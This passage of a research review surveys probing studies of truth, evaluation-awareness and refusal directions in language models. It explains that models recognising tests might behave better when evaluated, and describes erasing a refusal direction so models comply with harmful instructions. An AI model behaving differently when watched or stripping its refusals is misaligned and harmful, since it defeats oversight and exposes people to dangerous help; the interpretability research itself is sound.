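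These thresholds can make it look as if a relation becomes linearly decodable only above a certain model size. A relation whose pairs co-occur 2,500 times clears the threshold in the 7B model but not in the 1B model. Training the 1B model on twice as much text of the same kind would raise the count to 5,000, and it should then pass too. A researcher who tested only the original two models would probably conclude that only the larger one can represent the relation linearly. With 10,000 co-occurrences, both models pass and no onset appears. A linear map forms reliably above the thresholds, but some relations form one with fewer examples.

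The larger OLMo model needed a quarter as many examples as the smaller one. This would be an advantage of size if it held generally, but Merullo and colleagues point out that three models are too few to establish that. GPT-J and OLMo-7B are close in size, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of two. GPT-J's co-occurrences were counted over whole documents instead of training sequences, but this inflates the counts by only about 6%. The two OLMo models also come from different releases.

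Frequency in the training data doesn't fully explain which relations a model represents linearly. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. A model can evidently recall a set of facts without having one linear map that covers them. Conversely, at one point in training, the relation between foods and countries had a causality score of 65% when the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. On eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation with frequency fell to 0.42, perhaps because people rarely write such facts down.

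The correlation also does not show that frequency causes the linear map. Testing that would have required retraining models on altered data, which was too expensive. Relations that come up often in text, many of them about countries, could be easier to represent for some other reason. The researchers did show that linearity carries information about the training data. They fitted a model that predicts word frequencies from the quality of OLMo-7B's maps, then applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on a different dataset. The fitted model's estimates of how often the answers appeared were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on GPT-J's accuracy and output probabilities.

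### Why tracking truth helps a model predict text

No such count exists for truth, because text isn't labeled as true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a reason why a model would still learn to track truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the next one.

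The evidence for this tendency in real text is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the events did not happen, and two events from the same article both fell into that group about twice as often as chance would predict. But a sentence like "the talks did not take place" can be true, so clusters of events that didn't happen are a poor proxy for clusters of false statements.

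To measure how much a model could gain, the researchers designed an artificial language. Each text consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores whether the first pair is true must hedge when it predicts the second attribute. A model that checks the first pair knows whether to expect the right answer or a random one. If there are many possible attributes, the saving per prediction approaches

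*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) bits.

The saving is one bit when half the texts are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are true, and zero when all are true. So how strongly training pushes a model to represent truth depends on the mix of true and false text, whatever the model's size.

### How the signal becomes linear

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a network small enough to work through by hand, with one attention layer and no feed-forward step. The attention layer combines information from the subject and the attribute. For "France", it adds a signal for Paris and subtracts one for France, and for "Paris" it does the reverse. In a true statement such as "France, Paris", these contributions largely cancel. In "France, Rome", the layer adds Paris and Italy and subtracts France and Rome, so nothing cancels and the activation vector is longer than for the true statement.

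The next step, *layer normalization*, rescales every activation to the same length. Suppose one coordinate equals 1 for every statement, and the whole activation has length 1.25 for true statements and 2.5 for false ones. After rescaling to length 1, that coordinate is 0.8 for true statements and 0.4 for false ones, so a probe can separate them at a threshold of 0.6. Rescaling also makes the network assign higher probability to its stored facts after a true statement, because the signal for the right answer shrinks less.

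Before normalization, no linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones, for much the same reason as in the four-point example. Swapping the attributes in the true statements "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" gives the false statements "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Each word appears once in the true pair and once in the false pair, so a linear probe's scores add up to the same total for both pairs, and the probe cannot score both true statements above both false ones.

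### Facts first, truth later

The researchers then trained every part of a one-layer network on 512 subjects, with 99% of the texts true. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorized the facts and completed over 99% of true texts correctly. It gave the memorized answer just as high a probability after a false statement, even though the next attribute was then random. A linear probe began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the network began to give its memorized answers a lower probability after false statements.

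The network's size was the same throughout. After 5,000 batches, it had learned nearly every fact but did not yet have a linearly decodable representation of truth. When false texts were rarer, this representation appeared later. It still appeared when only one text in 1,000 was false, but not when all of them were true.

Size also matters in this experiment. Networks with a width of 32 ended training with an AUROC of about 0.5, whether they had 512 or 4,096 subjects to learn. At a width of 64, the AUROC was 0.92 with 512 subjects and 0.75 with 4,096. Widening the network from 128 to 256 brought no further gain. The networks with widths of 32 and 64 trained on the same kind of data, so data cannot explain the onset between them. Even when training favors representing truth, a network must be wide enough to do so.

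Ravfogel and colleagues again saw memorization followed by separation when they trained small transformers, this time with feed-forward layers, on English sentences about facts such as where people worked. They trained each network on a single relation and did not test whether its truth direction worked for other relations. The experiment therefore explains how a narrow truth direction could form, but not how a model could form the general one that Marks and Tegmark describe.

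Two checks on pretrained models are broadly in line with the theory. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. Steering the model along a difference-in-means truth direction tended to raise that probability again. The other check followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Each input contained four factual statements, and the statements leading up to the last one were either all true or all false. A linear probe had to tell which:

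| Training step | Last statement completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

With a pass mark of 0.70, the model fails at step 10,000 and passes at step 20,000, though its number of parameters hasn't changed. The two phases overlap more than in the toy network, since the AUROC rises while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that layer normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy network may therefore explain why training favors the separation, but not how it forms in Pythia.

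The best evidence against a purely data-based account also comes from Pythia. Its models were all trained on the same text, yet Ravulapalli and Chadha's results on names and tasks differed between the small models and the larger ones.

### Models of the same size that know different things

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared 14 models of about three billion parameters or fewer, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini scored each model once with a single axis, the main direction along which the activations of the two sentences in a pair differ, and once with a full logistic regression probe. The gap between the two scores estimates how much information about truth lies off the axis. Vicidomini also measured each model's knowledge as the share of 200 factual prompts it completed correctly.

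| Model | Prompts completed correctly | Single axis AUROC | Full probe AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding version | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat version | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
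| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31% | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.083 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.028 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat version | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Phi-2 | 38% | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.065 |
| Granite-1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite-3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

Vicidomini argues that the number of dimensions truth occupies depends on what a model knows. One direction holds most of the signal for facts the model knows, while the signal for facts it doesn't know is weaker and more spread out. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC gap was 0.051 for 45 very well-known facts and 0.062 for a more obscure set. That difference of 0.011 is half the sampling error of a single AUROC, which is about 0.022. The gap grew to 0.203 on a mixture of two datasets, but Vicidomini attributes most of this to the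 variety of the facts, which a single direction cannot fit.

The comparison between models is also mixed. According to Vicidomini, the gap shrinks within each family as knowledge grows. This is true of the two Llama models, but Qwen2.5-1.5B has more knowledge than the 0.5B model and a slightly larger gap. Of the two Granite models, the one with more knowledge also has a slightly larger gap. The chat version of Gemma completes fewer prompts than the base version and has almost no gap.

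In the table, the full probe's AUROC ranges from 0.644 to 0.831 among models with roughly one billion parameters. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, does no better than Qwen2.5-0.5B. Chat training raised Gemma-2-2B's score on the single axis by 0.10 without adding parameters, so a researcher who used only that axis could mistake the effect of chat training for an effect of size.

However, larger base models had higher full-probe scores in every family with more than one size. Different training also doesn't always change the score. TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B have the same architecture and nearly the same size but learned from different data, and the full probe scores 0.831 on both. In this set, size predicts the order of scores within a family quite well but is a poor guide to how models from different families compare.

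One of Vicidomini's findings shows how easily a few models can suggest an effect of size. In an earlier set of four models, competition between attention and feed-forward steps after the layer where truth is easiest to read seemed to depend on model size. In later measurements, switching off attention for three layers after that point lowered AUROC by 0.055 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.147 in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.004 and 0.020 in their smaller relatives. But it also lowered AUROC by 0.038 in TinyLlama and 0.045 in Granite-1B, while the drop was only 0.025 in Phi-2 and zero in Granite-3B, so the size of the drop no longer followed parameter count. With 250 pairs per model, most of these differences are close to the sampling error, and Vicidomini concludes that the data can neither support nor refute the idea.

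### Two studies of evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Probing studies use the term more narrowly, for any information in the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that linearly decodable information about whether a prompt is a test grows with model size according to a power law. They studied 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27B to 70B parameters. For each layer, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 203 short contrasting prompts, such as a question asking whether the model knows it is being evaluated. They then scored 400 other prompts, some typical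 of tests and some of ordinary use, by projecting the activations onto the direction and averaging over tokens. Their measure, the distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at the best layer, rises with size across the four families.

The study's design is a weak test of the power law. It lists ten models outside the Qwen family, not 15: five sizes of Gemma-3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama-3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Of these, only Gemma-3 has enough sizes to show whether the trend is smooth, and its largest model departs from the pattern. GPT-OSS-20B's score also depended heavily on the template used to format the conversation, which is unrelated to size.

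Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen2.5 out of the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size and its best layers were in unusual places. They suspected that Qwen models had seen evaluation data in training, citing earlier reports of contamination. That may be right, but leaving out a family partly because it breaks the trend makes the trend look more regular than it is across models in general.

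In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added Qwen2.5 back and tested more sizes per family, using the same 400 prompts and a similar probe. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = input, 1 = output) | Accuracy when asked |
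|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
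| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

In Gemma 2, the signal weakens with every increase in size. In Qwen2.5, it rises up to 3B, drops at 7B, then partly recovers. Llama-3.2-1B, the second-smallest model, has the highest AUROC, though it could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart when asked. Its accuracy is the least reliable in the table, since only 60% of its answers were usable.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test prompts. Given the first 60% of a question, no model came close to reproducing the rest, and every model predicted the questions less accurately than a comparison set. Simple memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the irregular results, though a model's training data could still have included a wide range of text about AI evaluations.

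The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Qwen2.5 is the only model family they share, and neither study found a steady rise with size in that family. Both found that the best layer of Qwen2.5-32B is the second from the input. They disagree mostly about whether such a family is evidence against the law or an exception to it.

### What the evaluation probes measure

Manek's study has its own weakness. It takes the probe direction from activations at a single token, the "A" or "B" that answers a contrasting prompt, but computes the score from an average over all the tokens of a different prompt, none of which is an answer. A direction that separates the two classes at an answer token may represent something else in the middle of a sentence, and the mismatch could vary with layer, model and family. A fall in AUROC might then mean only that the direction transfers less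 well between the two positions.

The sign of the score is arbitrary, as Manek notes, so an AUROC of 0.20 separates the prompts as well as one of 0.80, with the order reversed. Manek defines the peak as the highest AUROC across layers, which would miss a layer at 0.20. Chaudhary and colleagues use the distance from 0.5, which would count that layer. Part of the decline in Gemma 2 could come from this difference in scoring.

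Both studies also choose the best layer using the same prompts on which they report its score. With 200 prompts of each kind, an uninformative layer would score around 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of several dozen such layers will score higher by luck. The 0.586 for Gemma-2-27B could therefore reflect almost no signal.

Manek's main finding is a shift in the depth of the best layer. In Qwen2.5, this layer is near the output at 1.5B and 3B and near the input at 14B and 32B. Gemma 2 shows a weaker shift in the same direction, and in the two Llama models the best layer is in the middle. Manek tentatively suggests that small models rely on local cues that take many layers to process, while larger ones represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers.

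A simpler explanation seems to fit the numbers better. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.02 corresponds to the first one, and Manek reads activations before each layer's attention step. At that point the model has not yet combined any tokens, so the activation for "A" is the same in every prompt. If the layer numbering is literal, the probe's direction reflects only which letters the answers used, and its score is a weighted count of the words in the prompt. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.754. Even if the numbering is off by one, the activations have passed through only one layer, which allows little computation for recognizing that a prompt is a test. The best layer is also an unstable measure, because if an early and a late layer score almost equally, a tiny change can move the peak from one to the other.

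Test prompts tend to look different from ordinary ones. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user requests of similar length, then rewrote the user requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test items. When the training data included both formats for both classes, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe classified all the conversational test items correctly. The new probe may still have relied on a shortcut, since the conversational tests all came from one dataset and a language model had rewritten all the requests.

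Devbunova tested only one model, with a different training set from the one used in the two scaling studies. But if the scaling studies' test prompts also look like benchmark questions, a trend across sizes could reflect how strongly models represent formatting. A better comparison would use prompts like those in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which builds its probe from 16 pairs. The prompts in each pair share a task, match in style, length and topic, and differ only in the wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. Running such pairs through several sizes of one model family would hold the format fixed, and running them through different versions of one size would show how much training changes the result.

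## Refusal directions in small and large chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making explosives. Refusal is easier to test than evaluation awareness because it shows in the model's reply, so researchers can see whether changing the activations changes whether the model refuses. They have run this test on chat models with 0.5B to 72B parameters.

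### One direction in each of 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families: four sizes of Qwen, three of Llama-2, and two each of Yi, Gemma and Llama-3. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the single direction that controlled refusal best.

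Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models stop refusing many harmful instructions. Arditi and colleagues conclude that one direction is sufficient and necessary for refusal in each model.

The models ranged from 1.8B to 72B parameters and all had a direction that controls refusal, so the direction does not first appear at some size within that range. Finding it took only 256 labelled examples, far fewer than a probe for truth needs on a small model. Wu and Wei's fitted law for Qwen2.5 predicts that a probe on a 1.8B model needs about 2,600 labels to get halfway to its lowest possible error on truth, but only about 80 on harmful requests.

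Later studies found working refusal directions in two smaller chat models, the chat version of Qwen-1.5-0.5B (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*) and the 1B chat model of the OLMo-2 family (Labunets, 2026, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*). *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that a single direction also affects refusal in four newer models, from 7B to 20B, that write out their reasoning before answering.

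These results are weaker evidence of how abstract the concept is. The harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic and vocabulary, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. A small model that detects dangerous-sounding topics and a large one that detects harmful intent could both pass the test. Choosing the best direction separately for each model also tends to hide differences between sizes. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as an existence proof, and it does not measure how cleanly each model represents refusal.

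### Cones of directions

A model may have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for these directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from random vectors and adjusted them until the vectors controlled refusal while leaving ordinary answers mostly unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*.

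To picture a cone, take two perpendicular vectors and mix them in any proportions, without using negative amounts of either. The mixtures fill the quarter of the plane between the two vectors. Three perpendicular vectors bound a region like the corner of a room, where the edges are the vectors and the space between the walls contains the mixtures. In general, an *N*-dimensional cone contains every vector of the form

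λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λ_N**b**_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the vectors **b** have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Negative amounts are excluded because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. In a refusal cone, every mixture should control refusal, and the researchers checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within Qwen2.5, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in smaller models. The researchers suggest that width is a plausible reason, since the 1.5B model has only 1,536 coordinates, compared with 5,120 in the 14B model, and so has less room for distinct directions.

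A cone can exist even if only one direction matters. Suppose refusal depends entirely on how far an activation moves along a vector **d**. The squared cosines between **d** and *N* perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if all *N* vectors are equally close to **d**, each cosine is at most 1/√*N*. Moving along one edge of a two-dimensional cone then takes the activation up to 71% as far along **d** as moving the same distance along **d** itself, and up to 45% as far in a five-dimensional cone. If 45% is enough to trigger a refusal, adding any direction in the cone will trigger one. The edges should also fail first as dimensions increase, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed. However, this limit is the same at every model width, so it does not explain why smaller models do worse.

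The researchers also ran a stricter test for separate mechanisms. They found that erasing one of two perpendicular refusal directions could change how strongly the other appeared in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear. They therefore searched for directions that barely affect each other in this way, and found several that each influenced refusal much more than random vectors did. These directions are stronger evidence than the cones are that refusal has several components. But the comparison between model sizes used cones, so it does not show that larger models have more independent components. The trend in Qwen2.5 is consistent with the number of usable directions increasing gradually with model size, and all of these models have at least one.

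### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request leaves out essential information, asks for something the model cannot do, or assumes that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 such categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

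The refusal directions differed from one another. In Gemma, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to the directions for refusing incomplete or unsupported requests.

Adding the directions to the activations nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The researchers used 200 prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the replies. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies about being an AI, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

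A shared component could explain how directions 60 degrees apart can act like one control. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common vector and its own separate vector, where all these vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the common vector, so a strong push along any direction is also a strong push along the common vector. Joad and colleagues found support for this using *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one style or subject.

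The 11 directions are not fully interchangeable, though. The direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen and was the weakest in Llama. Differences between the other directions are hard to see when nearly every reply is a refusal. Erasing the direction for safety refusals did not remove all refusals of incomplete and unsupported requests, which a single common component would not explain.

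All three models have between 7B and 9B parameters, so the study cannot show whether small models have the same shared component. It does show that the number of refusal directions depends on how researchers count them. These models have many geometrically distinct refusal directions, but close to one if researchers group directions by their effect on whether the model refuses.

### How repetitive openings shape the geometry

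Labunets offers an explanation for why refusal is so concentrated in the first place. Many training examples pair a harmful request with a reply that starts with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". To make a particular first word more likely, a training step pushes the model's final activation in the direction

**w** − **w̄**.

**w** is the vector the model uses to score that word, and **w̄** is the average of the vectors for all words, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. If every refusal starts with the same word, **w** is the same in every example, so all the pushes share a direction. The argument strictly applies only to activations at the last layer, and Labunets tested how well it holds at earlier layers.

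*Stable rank* measures this by estimating how many directions a set of vectors effectively spreads over. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie along one line. If each distinct first word in a set of refusals counts as its own direction, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. It is 1.33 if three-quarters of the refusals start with "I", and 16 if 16 first words are equally common.

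In the OLMo-2 chat model, Labunets subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the activation for each of 60 harmful ones. The stable rank of the differences was only about 1 to 3, although the prompts covered many topics. Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with each copy's refusals starting with between one and 16 different words. To compare the copies fairly, Labunets measured each at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with a greater variety of first words had a higher stable rank, and a single direction had less influence on whether they refused.

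Every copy had the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. But the experiment is small, covering a single 1B model and English text. Labunets also estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test it, so the results do not show how well the directions carry over to new prompts.

A refusal direction may even control how a reply opens more than whether the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies models that decline factual questions because they do not know the answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, such refusals usually start with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". For 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, Kazei added a refusal direction to the activation at the last token of the prompt. When the added vector was about as long as the activation itself, 97% of the replies opened like refusals,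 but only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate.

Kazei compared three directions in this model: one from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder feature and one optimized to produce the opening words. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet all could produce the same openings. The probe's direction needed the greatest steering strength, so the direction chosen to separate the classes was again not the best for steering. These refusals concern missing knowledge, and Kazei did not test whether their direction matches the one for harmful requests.

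### The same model before and after refusal training

Du and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version that other developers had fine-tuned on example replies, and Meta's own chat model. They computed a refusal direction in each, added it to the activations for 100 harmless prompts, and counted the replies that began with a refusal:

| Direction taken from | Added to the base model | Added to the fine-tuned model | Added to the chat model |
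|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned model | – | 100% | 98% |
| Chat model | – | – | 100% |

The base model's direction had little in common with the other two. It barely affected the chat model, but it did work on the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's direction worked almost perfectly on the chat model, although the two models were trained separately.

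Du and colleagues used the base model's truth direction to change how the later versions judged statements. Unlike the refusal direction, it worked about as well as each version's own truth direction. On the six test datasets, the effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is complete success. So in this model, the truth direction forms while the model learns to predict text and survives later training, whereas refusal training largely creates or replaces the refusal direction.

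The released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B show a similar change. The base model rarely refused, and Labunets found no direction in it that controlled refusal. After fine-tuning on example replies, the model refused nearly all harmful test prompts, and Labunets found a direction that controlled refusal, which later training stages mostly preserved. Labunets notes that another method might find a refusal direction in the base model, and that the checkpoints differ in too many ways to show which part of training caused the change.

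Refusal may appear in such small models because developers train it directly, with many examples of what the model should say, whereas a model has to pick up truth from unlabelled text. Enough direct training may make up for a lack of parameters, as with the frequency thresholds for factual relations.

### Size, family and training

An informal replication posted on a forum in 2026 suggests that model family affects how many directions represent refusal. One direction was enough to control most refusals in Qwen-1.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but refusal seemed to be spread over several directions in Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. A single size threshold could explain the Llama results alone, but not all four, because Qwen-1.8B is smaller than Llama-3.2-3B. The replication was small, with at most 500 test prompts per model, and language models wrote the prompts and scored the replies.

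Kazei's results on unanswerable questions also differ by model family. When asked about events after their training data ended, Llama-3.2-3B refused 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused only about a third. Probes that distinguished refusals from wrong answers beat classifiers given only the question by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen, 16.3 in Gemma-2-2B and 2.2 in Llama, the largest of the three models. On two other sets of questions, the probes' lead in Llama was 18 to 25 points, so its refusals are not generally hard to decode.

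Kazei did test size within a family, but for a different signal, whether the model's answer would be correct. On one set of questions, the probe's lead over the question text was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama-3.2-3B. The lead changed little when Qwen more than doubled in size, but was far larger for the Llama model, even though it is smaller than Qwen3-4B. Kazei suggests that post-training is responsible, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they tended to get wrong.

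Models of different sizes from one family can word their refusals differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the form of refusals, such as whether they apologize or appeal to ethics. Llama models of 8B and 70B were nearly alike, differing by an average of 2.4 percentage points per feature. Qwen3 models of 8B and 32B differed by an average of 8.7 points, and the share of refusals with an apology or expression of regret rose from 14% at 8B to 61% at 32B. If wording shapes the geometry as Labunets found, a comparison of sizes within a family can also pick up differences in refusal style. This could be true of the cones in Qwen2.5, although nobody has checked whether its models differ in this way.

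Size may still affect how strongly a model responds to steering. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, gave three Llama-2 chat models a choice between an answer that refused a request and one that complied, and steered them towards one or the other. The effect shrank as the models grew. The researchers fitted the curve

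*y* = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42*x*),

where *y* is the largest effect and *x* is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, the effect falls by more than half between 7B and 13B, and by only about a tenth between 13B and 70B.

The exponential curve has three constants and was fitted to only three models, so the fit cannot test whether steering's effect declines exponentially. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional layers in larger models weaken the effect of the added vector, but they did not test this. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in the same three Llama-2 models when they let the models write full replies, so the larger models do have one. Steering would have less effect in the larger models if the added vectors were shorter relative to the activations, even if those models represented refusal just as clearly.

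## Whether larger models hold one truth direction or several

The number of truth directions in a model, like the number of refusal directions, depends on how researchers count them. A claim that truth becomes decodable at a certain size has to specify whether the direction that appears at that size works for every kind of statement or is one of several that each work for some kinds.

### Affirmed and negated statements

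Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced this failure to a second direction. In models including Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B, they found a plane in activation space where true and false statements separate. One direction in the plane, the *general truth direction*, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other reverses with *polarity*, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated, like the reversing feature in the number comparisons.

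In symbols, the activation for a statement is roughly

**a** = **μ** + *τ***t**_G + *τp***t**_P

where **μ** is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity, *τ* is +1 for true and −1 for false, and *p* is +1 for affirmed and −1 for negated. The vectors **t**_G and **t**_P are the general and polarity-dependent directions.

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. After subtracting the averages, four statements about Paris have these coordinates:

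| Statement | *τ* | *p* | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the affirmed pair has the direction (2, 4). It scores the true affirmed statement 10 and the false one −10, but it scores the true negated statement −6 and the false one 6. A probe trained on the negated pair has the direction (2, −4) and scores the false affirmed statement above the true one. Adding the two directions gives (4, 0), which scores both true statements 4 and both false ones −4. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 8), the polarity-dependent direction.

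Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on this idea. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the detector fits one direction that predicts truth and another that predicts whether a statement is negated, then classifies each statement from its positions along the two. The second direction lets it use a different boundary between true and false for negated statements. The detector was right on 95% of simple lies and 82% of more realistic ones, 12 and 11 percentage points better than an earlier method. A forum summary of the detector's paper, *Truth is Universal*, gives 95% rather than 82% for the realistic lies.

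### The same plane in a 1.5B model

All three of those models have at least seven billion parameters. Vicidomini looked for the same structure in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmed statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmed facts but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The sum of the affirmed and negated directions had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated facts.

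If the model had only a polarity-dependent feature, the two directions would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, and their sum would be noise. Their cosine was −0.415, so the model also has a general feature. By the formula from the earlier two-feature calculation, the polarity-dependent feature is about 1.6 times as strong as the general one.

Bao and colleagues' probes failed on negated statements in Llama-2-7B, which is some of the best evidence that small models lack a general truth direction. This evidence is weakened by Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has a general direction even though probes on it would fail the same test badly. Bao and colleagues left the two-direction method out of their study, partly because they found that the affirmed and general directions become more alike in more capable models. That is a fair reason to skip the method on Llama-3.1-70B, but it could have changed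 the result for the weaker models.

Vicidomini also mixed affirmed and negated pairs and looked for the direction along which true and false sentences differ most. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and only 0.157 with the general one. This adds to the suspicion that Marks and Tegmark's plots missed a general truth direction in LLaMA-2-7B.

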